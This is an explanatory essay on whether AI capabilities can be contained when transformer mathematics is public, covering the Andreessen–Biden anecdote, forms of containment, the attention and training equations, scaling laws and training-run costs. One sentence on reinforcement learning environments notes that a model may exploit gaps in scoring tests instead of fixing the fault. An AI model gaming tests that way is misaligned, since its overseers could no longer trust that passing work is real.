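# Can AI be contained when the mathematics of transformers is public?

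## What does it mean that the mathematics of AI is public, and what would containing AI mean?

Large language models are programs that produce text, code and other material by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a sequence. Nearly all of them use the transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google published in 2017. An architecture is the fixed sequence of mathematical operations that turns a model's input into its output, and this one now appears in textbooks, university courses and free software. The models have become capable enough that governments worry about who can use them, for instance to attack computer networks or to help make biological weapons. Containment means keeping such a capability from some actors. People in AI policy disagree about whether this is possible when the underlying mathematics is public, and they often mean different things by "the mathematics"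 and by "containment".

The dispute owes much of its fame to one conversation. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, met officials of the Biden administration in May 2024. By his account, he told them that he did not see how they could lock AI down when its mathematics was already taught everywhere, and they answered that the government had once classified whole areas of physics and could do the same again. He first told the story in July 2024, on a podcast in which he and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump for president. As Fortune reported at the time, he called the officials' reply "verbatim" and said that they had threatened to classify any area of mathematics that seemed to lead in a bad direction. He could not tolerate the idea, he said, of linear algebra becoming a state secret. (Linear algebra is the mathematics of vectors and matrices.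 Undergraduates learn it, and it makes up most of the arithmetic in a transformer.)

The story reached a larger audience that December, when the journalist Bari Weiss interviewed Andreessen for The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. The meetings had left him "very scared", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), and played a key part in his endorsement of Trump.

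It is hard to say how far to believe this story, because its versions agree only in part. In a later interview, which Mind Matters quotes, Andreessen said that "we" had told the officials they could not ban open-source AI because it was "just math and code on the internet", and the reply now placed the classification of physics in the Cold War. In The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (February 2026), Horowitz said that he had made the argument himself and that a single official had replied, "Yes, we can do that", adding that the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s. Both men remember an official who compared AI with nuclear physics and claimed a power to restrict it, but only Andreessen's versions include a threat to use that power. This difference is considerable, because an official can say that the state could do something without announcing a plan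 to do it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs, but it classified no mathematics.

Both investors also had reasons to tell the strongest version of the story. Their firm funds start-ups, they were campaigning for Biden's opponent, and The Free Press disclosed that Andreessen and his wife had been early investors in it. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* reproduces a passage from their July podcast in which they listed the chief of staff Jeff Zients, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan and the commerce secretary Gina Raimondo among the people they had met, but did not attribute the remark to any of them. There is no official's account to compare with theirs. The advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, called the account "True" when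 a clip of it circulated again in early 2026, but his support adds little evidence because he held no post under Biden.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, disputed part of Andreessen's account. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* reported that Weiss asked him about Andreessen's further claim that the administration wanted only a few large AI companies, protected from competition and working closely with the government. "I don't think it's true", Altman answered, saying he had sat in a room with the administration and other companies and had never heard anything of the kind. Because he was in comparable meetings, his testimony counts against the claim about market structure. It doesn't address the remark about physics, which Weiss had not asked him about.

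Readers can judge the argument without settling who said what. Horowitz, who put it more carefully than Andreessen, said that anyone who regulates models is either "outlawing parts of math" or telling people that they "can't do enough math". The first policy restricts what people may know, while the second restricts how much calculation they may carry out, which a government can do without banning any textbooks.

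### How the transformer came to be public

Eight researchers, nearly all of them at Google, published the transformer's design openly in *Attention Is All You Need* in June 2017 and presented the paper that December at the field's main conference. They wanted to improve machine translation and tested the design mostly on translating English into German and French. Google also released code, so other groups could run the method without reconstructing it from the paper.

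This was normal. Machine learning developed in universities, and its researchers had fought for open access well before companies took an interest. In 2001, some forty members of the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned in favour of a free alternative. Technology companies that later hired these researchers had to let them keep publishing. Apple, which had kept its AI work secret, began allowing publication at the end of 2016, partly because secrecy made recruitment difficult. Companies also benefited from publishing because outsiders tested and improved what they released, and a better translation system did not seem to need hiding.

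The custom has since weakened among leading developers. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. "Public mathematics" therefore means the 2017 transformer design and whatever researchers have published since, but not a full description of a current frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given date).

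### What a model is made of

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a Cambridge dissertation, uses the common "AI triad" of algorithms, data and compute. For the question of containment, it helps to divide algorithms into the architecture and the training procedure, and to list the skill of the people doing the work and the finished model separately.

| Ingredient | What it is | Who can get it |
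|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The fixed sequence of operations from input to output | Public in its basic form; developers often keep the latest refinements private |
| Training method | The procedure that sets the model's weights from data: a loss, which measures the model's error, an optimiser, which adjusts the weights to reduce it, and later stages that shape the model's behaviour | Main methods public; the exact recipe for a frontier model usually private |
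| Data | The text, code, images and other material from which the model learns | Sometimes public; the cleaned and selected mixture usually private |
| Compute | The calculation needed to train or run a model, and the chips that perform it | For sale or rent, to buyers with enough money and, in some countries, a licence |
| Know-how | Practical skill in making large training runs work | Partly in print; much of it stays with experienced staff |
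| Weights | The numbers that the model learns in training | Sometimes public; usually private for frontier models |

Andreessen's claim fits the top two rows fairly well and the others badly. Compute consists of chips, buildings and electricity, not information, so no publication can give it to readers. Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The totals are very large, and Kembery wrote in 2024 that a model trained on ten times GPT-4's compute could cost billions of dollars.

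Weights are information, but they cannot be worked out from the architecture alone. Someone who knows that a line has the form y = ax + b still does not know its a and b. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion such numbers, and only training could set them. The weights and the architecture together make up the working model. Anyone who copies the weights gets the result of training without repeating it, but still needs compute to run the model.

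Developers let outsiders use their models in two ways, and the choice matters a great deal for containment. With open weights, anyone may download the weights and run the model on their own machines. With hosted access, users send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers, and the weights stay on those servers. Developers keep weights private largely for commercial reasons. Kembery says that giving away a very expensive model's architecture, weights and data would be "financial suicide", or would at least greatly help competitors. Some companies still give away weights to win users or weaken a rival's market position.

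Even when a model is available only through hosted access, another developer can copy some of its capability by training a new model on its outputs, which is called distillation and doesn't require the original weights. Horowitz complained on the 2024 podcast that the White House officials, who expected only a few companies to deploy big models, had apparently never heard of distillation.

Know-how is the ingredient that people in this debate most easily forget. Part of it is tacit knowledge, gained by practice, that written descriptions do not convey, such as a sense of why a training run has started to go wrong. It spreads when people change jobs, and governments can slow that spread a little but cannot reverse it.

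These ingredients all change over time. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given level of capability, reduces how much compute a would-be builder has to buy. This is why proliferation is of interest. Proliferation is the spread of an AI capability to more actors, through their own training runs, downloaded or stolen weights, or distillation.

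### Four things that containment can mean

A government that wants to contain an AI capability may have any of four goals, and the fact that the architecture is public affects each one differently.

Prevention is the most demanding kind of containment. It means that the actors in question never get the capability, so it fails if even one of them gets it by any route.

Delay means only that some people get an AI capability later than they otherwise would. Its value depends on what others do with the time. A year's delay may be very valuable if software companies use it to repair the weaknesses that a new model can find before attackers have an equivalent model, but it is worth very little if nobody repairs anything.

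Limiting the number of holders means accepting that some actors have the capability and trying to keep them few. In effect, Andreessen accused the Biden officials of planning this, with two or three large companies as the holders. A small group is easier to watch and bargain with, but it also concentrates power, which was Andreessen's objection.

Keeping the power to withdraw access is the aim that restricts a model least on the day of release, since in principle everybody may use it, but somebody must be able to switch it off. In mid-2026 Techdirt, in a piece fiercely critical of the Trump administration and the two investors, reported that the US government had made the AI company Anthropic turn off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Dean Ball, a former policy adviser in Trump's White House, likewise wrote that the administration had revoked public access to Fable. Anthropic could comply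 because the models ran under its control. The 2017 paper was still public, but that did not affect the shutdown. If Anthropic had released the weights, people would have kept running their copies.

Making the architecture public can defeat prevention but still leave room for delay. Suppose a frontier model costs $100 million to train (a round figure, chosen for the arithmetic) and its developer keeps the weights secure. Kembery cites a projection from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that at the trends of the time the cost of training to any given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. On that trend, a group with $1 million waits a little over three years for the price to fall a hundredfold, and a group with $100,000 waits the full five. Because the architecture is public, no secrecy order can stop either group from knowing what to build,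 and if they can also find the data and the skill, prevention fails once the price has fallen far enough. But they still have to wait, because compute is too expensive for them until then. A government that can keep chips scarce, or keep the weights from being stolen, still has those years to work with.

The delay in this example is uncertain. Part of the fall in price comes from algorithmic progress, so newly published research could shorten the delay, even though the 2017 paper has already had its effect. The projection also extrapolates a trend that may not continue.

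Still, distinguishing prevention from delay helps expose a common mistake. Horowitz argues that secrecy around nuclear physics "didn't do anything positive", because the Soviet Union got the bomb anyway. That is good evidence that secrecy failed to prevent the bomb's spread, but he does not consider whether it delayed the Soviet Union.

### The main positions

Andreessen and Horowitz argue that trying to control AI is futile because the knowledge is already public. Horowitz adds that restricting knowledge is dangerous in any case.

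Others reply that control must move to the ingredients that are not public, compute and weights. Kembery sets out the case for compute: only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, the size of a run gives some warning of what the model will be able to do, and chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. One familiar instrument is export control law, which requires a licence before listed goods, software or technical information go to foreign persons or countries. But Kembery doubts that compute controls will be enough as small, decentralised and open-weight models improve. Controls on weights divide even people who accept the general approach. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes an "open-weight paradox" in the industry's current policy statements. These statements acknowledge that open weights can spread innovation, help cyber defenders and keep a few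 companies from monopolising AI, benefits that a ban would give up.

The most restrictive position is that containment requires governments to stop the training of dangerous models and restrict further research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They would restrict research because, if algorithms keep improving, a limit on chips strict enough today will later allow a dangerous training run.

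## What do the published equations tell a reader to do?

A language model is a long calculation that starts from a piece of text and ends with a probability for every piece of text that could come next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) gives almost every step, and a reader with school algebra can follow them. The paper's model was built for translation, so it had an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation one token at a time. OpenAI's GPT models and most of their successors keep only the decoder, which makes the calculation shorter.

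### From text to the next token

The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list. Vaswani and colleagues used a shared list of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. These numbers are only labels, so the program uses each one to look up a row in a table. The row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers called a vector. Its length, called the model's width, is 512 in the standard version of the 2017 model.

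The attention formula by itself treats the tokens as an unordered collection, so word order has to be added separately. The 2017 transformer calculates a second vector from each token's position, using sines and cosines, and adds it to the token's embedding.

Attention comes next. It is the step in which a token's vector takes in information from other tokens. In "The bank raised its interest rates", for example, a useful vector for "its" has to contain something about "bank". The program multiplies each token's vector by three matrices (grids of numbers that the model has learned) and so makes three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares queries with keys to decide how much of each value to mix in. The whole step is one line:

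Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one per row. The small T swaps the rows and columns of K, so that QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and it is large when the vectors point the same way. The letter d is the number of entries in each query and key. Softmax turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It does this by raising e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Multiplying these weights by V then gives a weighted average of the values.

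A reader can work through a case with two tokens by hand. Let the query be (1, 0), the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), the values (2, 0) and (0, 4), and d = 2. The dot products are 1 and 0. Dividing by √2 gives 0.71 and 0. Raising e to those powers gives 2.03 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 3.03, gives weights of about 0.67 and 0.33. The output is 0.67 × (2, 0) + 0.33 × (0, 4), or about (1.34, 1.32). The first token's value gets about twice as much weight as the second's because the query matches the first key better.

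Dividing by √d helps the model to train. If the entries of the queries and keys are random numbers with a typical size of about 1, their dot products typically have a size of about √d, which is 8 when d is 64. If two tokens' scores differ by 8, the higher-scoring token gets 99.97% of their combined weight. When the weights are that lopsided, small changes to the learned numbers barely alter the output, which hinders training because it works by making small changes. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why unscaled attention did worse with long vectors.

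"Attention Is All You Need" adds two refinements to the attention calculation. The model runs several of these calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. The standard version has eight heads, each using vectors with 64 entries. The decoder also sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which gives it a weight of zero. Otherwise a model in training could copy the next word instead of predicting it.

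After attention, each token's vector passes through a feed-forward step on its own:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here x is the vector, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. W₁ expands the vector from 512 entries to 2,048, the max replaces every negative entry with zero, and W₂ brings the vector back to 512 entries. Without the max, the two multiplications would amount to a single one and the extra width would add nothing.

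The program adds the result of each step to that step's input vector and rescales the sum to keep the numbers at a steady size. One attention step and one feed-forward step make up a layer of a GPT-style model, and the model repeats the layer with different matrices each time. The 2017 decoder had six layers and GPT-3 has 96. At the end, one more matrix converts the last vector into a score for every token in the list, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

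### Where the numbers come from

The numbers in the matrices start out random, and training adjusts them step by step.

The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. At each position in the training text, it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11, and a probability of 1 gives 0. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next token.

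Training then requires each weight's gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. In the final softmax, the gradient for the right token's input score is p − 1, so at p = 0.25 it is −0.75, and raising that score by 0.1 lowers the loss by roughly 0.075. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to find the gradients in the rest of the model, working backwards from the loss and multiplying rates of change. If raising some weight by one unit raises the score by two, that weight's gradient is 2 × −0.75 = −1.5. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made the method famous in 1986.

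An optimiser turns gradients into changes. The 2017 paper used Adam, which Kingma and Ba had published in 2014. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

weight ← weight − η · m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change (0.9 and 0.98 in 2017), and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. On the first step, the corrected averages are g and g². With a gradient of −1.5 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight rises by 0.01 × 1.5/1.5 = 0.01. A gradient of −150 would give the same step. This keeps a few weights with very large gradients from ruining the training run.

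A model with only this training continues documents, and may continue a question with more questions. To make an assistant, developers first train the model on sample conversations with the same loss. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a person or a program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues described how to learn from human preferences in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which appeared in June 2017, the same month as the transformer paper. They worked with simulated robots and video games, but the procedure carries over to text. People compare two outputs and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each output a score r such that

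probability that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 1.1 points more than answer B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 75%. Training then adjusts the main model to produce higher-scoring answers, so people don't have to judge every answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied this procedure to GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022).

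Training on mathematics and programming doesn't need a human judge, because a program can compare the answer with the known one or run the code. The Chinese company DeepSeek described this kind of training in its *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025). Its algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, has the model answer the same question several times and subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. If one of four answers is right, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0 and the average is 0.25, so the difference is +0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each of the others. The algorithm divides these differences by the spread of the scores, then raises the probability of the tokens in the right answer and lowers it for the rest. If all four answers are right, or all are wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

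DeepSeek still used the algorithm for the model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, first on examples and then with reinforcement learning, and distilled them into one model. So Andreessen's claim that the mathematics is already public holds for the later stages of training as well as the architecture.

### How short the description is

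Simple counting shows how little an architecture takes to state. Attention needs four matrices per layer: three to make the queries, keys and values, and one to combine the results of the heads. Each has width × width entries. The two feed-forward matrices have width × 4 × width entries each. That makes 4 + 8 = 12 times the square of the width, and for the whole model

number of weights ≈ 12 × layers × width²

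With GPT-3's 96 layers and width of 12,288, this gives about 174 billion parameters, within 1% of the official 175 billion. The number of layers and the width therefore nearly determine the model's size, and most of the remaining difference is the embedding table.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has fitted the whole procedure into a single file of plain Python. The program, which he describes in his post *microgpt* (2026), uses no AI libraries. It trains a small GPT-style model and then generates text with it. His announcement of 11 February, quoted in gu-log's *Karpathy's Ultimate Reduction* (2026), gave its length as 243 lines, and Bansal (2026) repeated that figure two days later in *How Andrej Karpathy Built a Working Transformer in 243 Lines of Code*. By then Karpathy's own post gave 200, so he had probably shortened the program. His file on GitHub has 175 lines, counting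 comments but not blank lines.

The program downloads a list of 32,033 first names and trains a model to generate new ones. The model has one layer and a width of 16. The formula gives 12 × 1 × 16² = 3,072 weights, and the tables for letters and positions bring the total to 4,192. Training runs for 1,000 steps, one name per step, so it uses only about 3% of the list and finishes in about a minute on Karpathy's MacBook. The loss starts near 3.3, the value for guessing evenly among 27 tokens, and falls to about 2.37, equivalent to guessing evenly among 11. The generated names include "kamon", "karai" and "vialan".

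As supplied, Karpathy's model can produce only short strings of lower-case letters, because its tokens are the 26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name, and it can take in at most 16 tokens at once. Training it on a different text file would give it a different vocabulary, and Karpathy suggests city names or short poems. It could not answer a question, because 4,192 weights are too few to store the facts or the grammar it would need.

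Karpathy calls the microgpt file "the full algorithmic content of what is needed" and says that everything else is "just efficiency". This is fair for training on text and generating it, though the file contains no reinforcement learning. But large models depend on that efficiency. GPT-3 has about 40 million times as many weights as microgpt and trained on about 40 million times as many tokens, some 300 billion. If running time grows in proportion to both, the same program on the same laptop would need around three billion years to train GPT-3. The file is good evidence that nobody can make the algorithm secret again, since a student could retype it in an afternoon, but it is no evidence that the student could build a GPT-3.

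### What has changed since 2017

Researchers have replaced many parts of the 2017 design, and they have published the replacements too. Three kinds of change matter most.

Mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many, called experts, and a small learned calculation chooses a few of them for each token. The model can then have far more weights than it uses for each token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* described the method in January 2017, before the transformer was published. Noam Shazeer co-wrote both papers, and the transformer paper compared its translation scores with those of the earlier one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them per token, about 3%. The formula for GPT-3's size doesn't work for such a model, because each layer has many feed-forward networks.

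*RoFormer* (Su et al., 2021) introduced rotary positions, which changed how word order enters the calculation. The program rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, instead of adding a position vector to the embedding. Rotating two vectors by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so position affects the score only through the distance between the tokens. For example, if a query and a key are both (1, 0) before rotation and the angle is 30 degrees per position, their dot product is 0.87 when they are one position apart and 0 when they are three apart. Real models use many angles at once so that both nearby and distant tokens remain distinguishable.

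The largest body of work is on reducing the computation and memory that attention needs. Attention compares every query with every key, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. The program also has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text. Grouped-query attention shrinks this store by having several heads share one set of keys and values. Sliding-window attention limits each token to a fixed number of recent ones. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Pavlichenko, 2026) describes an open-weight model that combines both, with the sliding window on three of every four layers. The model also has 64 experts and uses eight per token.

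DeepSeek went further with V4. In some layers, the model merges the keys and values of each short run of tokens into one entry, then uses only the entries that best match the query. In others, it merges much longer runs and uses all the resulting entries. A separate window keeps the most recent tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek estimates that, with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much calculation per token as its predecessor.

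| Part | The 2017 transformer | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Attention, then feed-forward | Attention, then feed-forward |
| Word order | Sines and cosines added to the embeddings | Rotary positions, on 64 entries of each query and key |
| Attention | Over all permitted tokens, one by one | Over compressed groups of tokens, plus a window of recent ones |
| Feed-forward step | One network per layer | Many experts per layer, a few active for each token |
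| Link between layers | Each step's result added to its input | Several parallel streams, which learned matrices mix |
| Optimiser | Adam | Muon for most weights, a variant of Adam for the rest |
| Prediction | The next token | The next token, with extra training on tokens further ahead |

DeepSeek states that V4 retains the transformer architecture, but the table supports this only for the layout and hardly at all for the parts inside it. A programmer who knew only the 2017 paper would recognise the order of the steps but could not run V4's weights, because the matrices would not fit the old equations. This matters little for containment, since DeepSeek also published the new equations. Its report even gives the numerical coefficients of Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of an update across its directions, and the company released code to settle any detail the text leaves unclear.

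Some designers have moved further from the 2017 transformer and replaced attention in many layers. Linear attention and state space models compress all the earlier text into a summary of fixed size, which saves memory but loses the ability to retrieve any single token exactly. Most such designs therefore keep some ordinary attention. Jamba, a hybrid from 2024, has one layer of full attention for about every seven layers of a state space model called Mamba, so whether it is still a transformer depends partly on how the word is defined.

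In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined how common these departures are. They catalogued a selection of 59 model releases from 14 families up to September 2026 and separately compared 11 of the strongest open-weight models. Designs were becoming more varied, and more models mixed different mechanisms from layer to layer. Yet the strongest models still used direct retrieval of individual tokens, the central idea of the 2017 transformer. Where a developer had disclosed too little about a design, Tan and colleagues recorded it as undisclosed.

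Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI until early 2024, writes that production models in general keep the core structure of attention and feed-forward steps. He is well placed to know about the closed frontier models of that time, but there is no public description of newer ones to check.

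## What stands between the equations and a capable model?

A student who has retyped Karpathy's program has the algorithm but very little else needed to build a capable model. The largest missing requirement is compute, and a short rule gives how much it takes.

### The 6ND rule

When a program multiplies a vector by a matrix, each number in the matrix takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Nearly all of a transformer's weights sit in such matrices, so running the model on one token takes about 2 FLOP per weight. Training then works backwards through the model and needs two sets of gradients at each matrix. The optimiser needs the gradients of the matrix's own weights, and backpropagation needs the gradients of the matrix's inputs in order to carry on to the layer before. Each set takes about as much work as the original multiplication, which adds 4 FLOP per weight. The total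 is 6 FLOP for every weight and every token:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights, or parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived the rule this way in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, leaving out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which are a small part of the work unless the text is very long. For GPT-3, the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the weights that each token uses.

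### What the scaling laws predict

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters, with enough text, lowered the loss by about 5%. The model's shape mattered surprisingly little. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Keeping the number of layers secret therefore protects very little of value.

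Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula with three parts:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as the model trains on more text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues used roughly the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and over four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

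"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) advised putting most extra compute into larger models, and for two years developers built models that were too big for their training text. GPT-3, for example, was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) gave a rule of thumb of about 20. The earlier paper had been the best public advice, and developers needed compute to discover that it was wrong.

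The formula also predicts quickly diminishing returns. Halving the middle term takes 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the last takes about 12 times as many tokens, so halving both takes roughly 90 times the compute. The formula predicts average loss, not the point at which a model becomes able to find a flaw in a web browser. It also assumes that the architecture and training data stay the same, as *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out, but developers change both all the time. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run.

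### Three training runs

Nvidia's H100 and H800 chips can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, but they spend much of their time waiting for data. The table assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second for each chip and a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Time on one chip | Time on a cluster | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that matches GPT-2's test score | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 30 hours | 8 chips: under 4 hours | $60 |
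| DeepSeek-V3, main training stage | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 260 years | 2,048 chips: 47 days | $4.6 million |
| Epoch's largest published estimate as of September 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40,000 years | 100,000 chips: 145 days | $690 million |

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had about 1.6 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model of that size takes 6 × 1.6 billion × 32 billion, or 3.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is about 213 chip-hours, or about $430 at the rental price in the table. Matching GPT-2's test score costs less, because better methods and data let a smaller run do as well. Karpathy has also published a program for this, *nanochat*. In January 2026, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he reported beating GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. He put the cost of the original training at about $43,000. By March he and a contributor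 had cut the time to about two hours and the price to $48.

Documentation on Mintlify lists 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the January run, which works out to 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip. The assumed rate is therefore not too high, at least for eight chips in a single machine. Karpathy says talking to the finished model is like talking to a kindergartener.

DeepSeek-V3 was close to the frontier when DeepSeek (2024) described it. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, one chip would need 8.2 billion seconds, or 260 years, and 2,048 chips would need 47 days. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours (chip-hours) for this stage, which is 54 days on its cluster of 2,048 H800s. Each chip therefore averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP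 per second.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubted DeepSeek's numbers, but its comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supports them. Llama took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, 11 times DeepSeek-V3's total of 2.788 million. It also uses 11 times as many parameters per token and, by Meta's account, trained on a similar amount of text, so the rule that compute grows with parameters times tokens predicts a gap of about this size. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas to estimate about 2.5 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3. Anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters, but the number of training tokens is known only from DeepSeek's own report.

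The cost figure that made headlines, $5.576 million, is 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per hour. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and all trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The trial runs were substantial. To test just two of its ideas, DeepSeek trained four pairs of smaller models, with and without the change, and by the 6ND rule those eight runs took about a tenth of the compute of V3's main training stage. The figure also excludes salaries, and it is based on renting the chips. Buying 2,048 of them at $30,000 each (a round figure) would cost about $61 million. DeepSeek also distilled V3's reasoning ability from one of its R1 models, which must have kept the last stage of training cheap, but the figure excludes the cost of producing that R1 model.

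The third run, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is about 150 times larger than DeepSeek-V3's. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, had published no estimate above that size by September 2025, though leading developers have probably exceeded it since. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, the run would take 100,000 chips 12.5 million seconds, or 145 days. Few organisations could find that many chips in one place, whatever they were willing to pay.

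### What the papers leave out

A group that had the chips and had read everything published would still lack a lot, most obviously the training data. DeepSeek describes its 14.8 trillion tokens in only a few sentences, which say that the data has more mathematics and programming than the previous model's, covers more languages and contains less repetition. It doesn't list the sources or the rules for filtering out text. Such choices matter a good deal. The largest recent improvement on Karpathy's nanochat leaderboard, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, came with a switch to different training text. But Nvidia had compiled that text and given it away, so better training data is sometimes public too.

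Getting enough text is a further problem for large runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model of about 2 trillion parameters on about 41 trillion tokens. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) describes good text as an emerging bottleneck. A developer who runs short has to repeat text, generate it with other models or pay people to write it.

Reinforcement learning needs environments, which papers disclose even less often. An environment is a set of tasks and a program that scores attempts at them. For example, a task might be to repair a known fault in a copy of a software project, scored by tests that a correct repair should pass. A developer needs many thousands of tasks that the model sometimes completes and sometimes fails. The scoring must also be sound, because the model may learn to exploit a gap in the tests instead of repairing the fault.

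The chips for this stage need not be expensive. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax used 512 H800s for three weeks of reinforcement learning on its M1 model, at a cost of about $530,000. People also have to write and check the tasks, and published figures for that cost are much harder to find.

Then there are the settings, such as the learning rate and the number of examples per update. A learning rate that suits a small model can make the loss of a large one shoot upwards, and nobody can afford to try twenty values at full size. Developers try things out on small models and extrapolate, which isn't always safe. When DeepSeek trained models to predict one extra token ahead, the smaller of its two test models gained 3.3 points on MMLU, a broad examination of knowledge, while the larger lost 0.9. (Most other scores rose at both sizes, so DeepSeek kept the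 method.)

DeepSeek published its final training settings in detail. The learning rate rises to 0.00022 over the first 2,000 steps, stays there until the model has trained on 10 trillion tokens, and then declines. A rival who copies the whole design can reuse these numbers, but one who changes the design may have to search for new ones.

Spreading training over thousands of chips is a large engineering job. Even at one byte each, DeepSeek-V3's weights would fill 671 gigabytes, and training also needs memory for gradients and the optimiser's running averages. An H800 chip holds 80 gigabytes. DeepSeek put different layers on different chips and spread each layer's experts over 64 of them. To reduce the time chips spend idle waiting for one another's results, its engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines and scheduled calculations to run while data is in transit. DeepSeek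 describes these methods at length, but a programmer still has to make them work on a particular cluster with its own faults.

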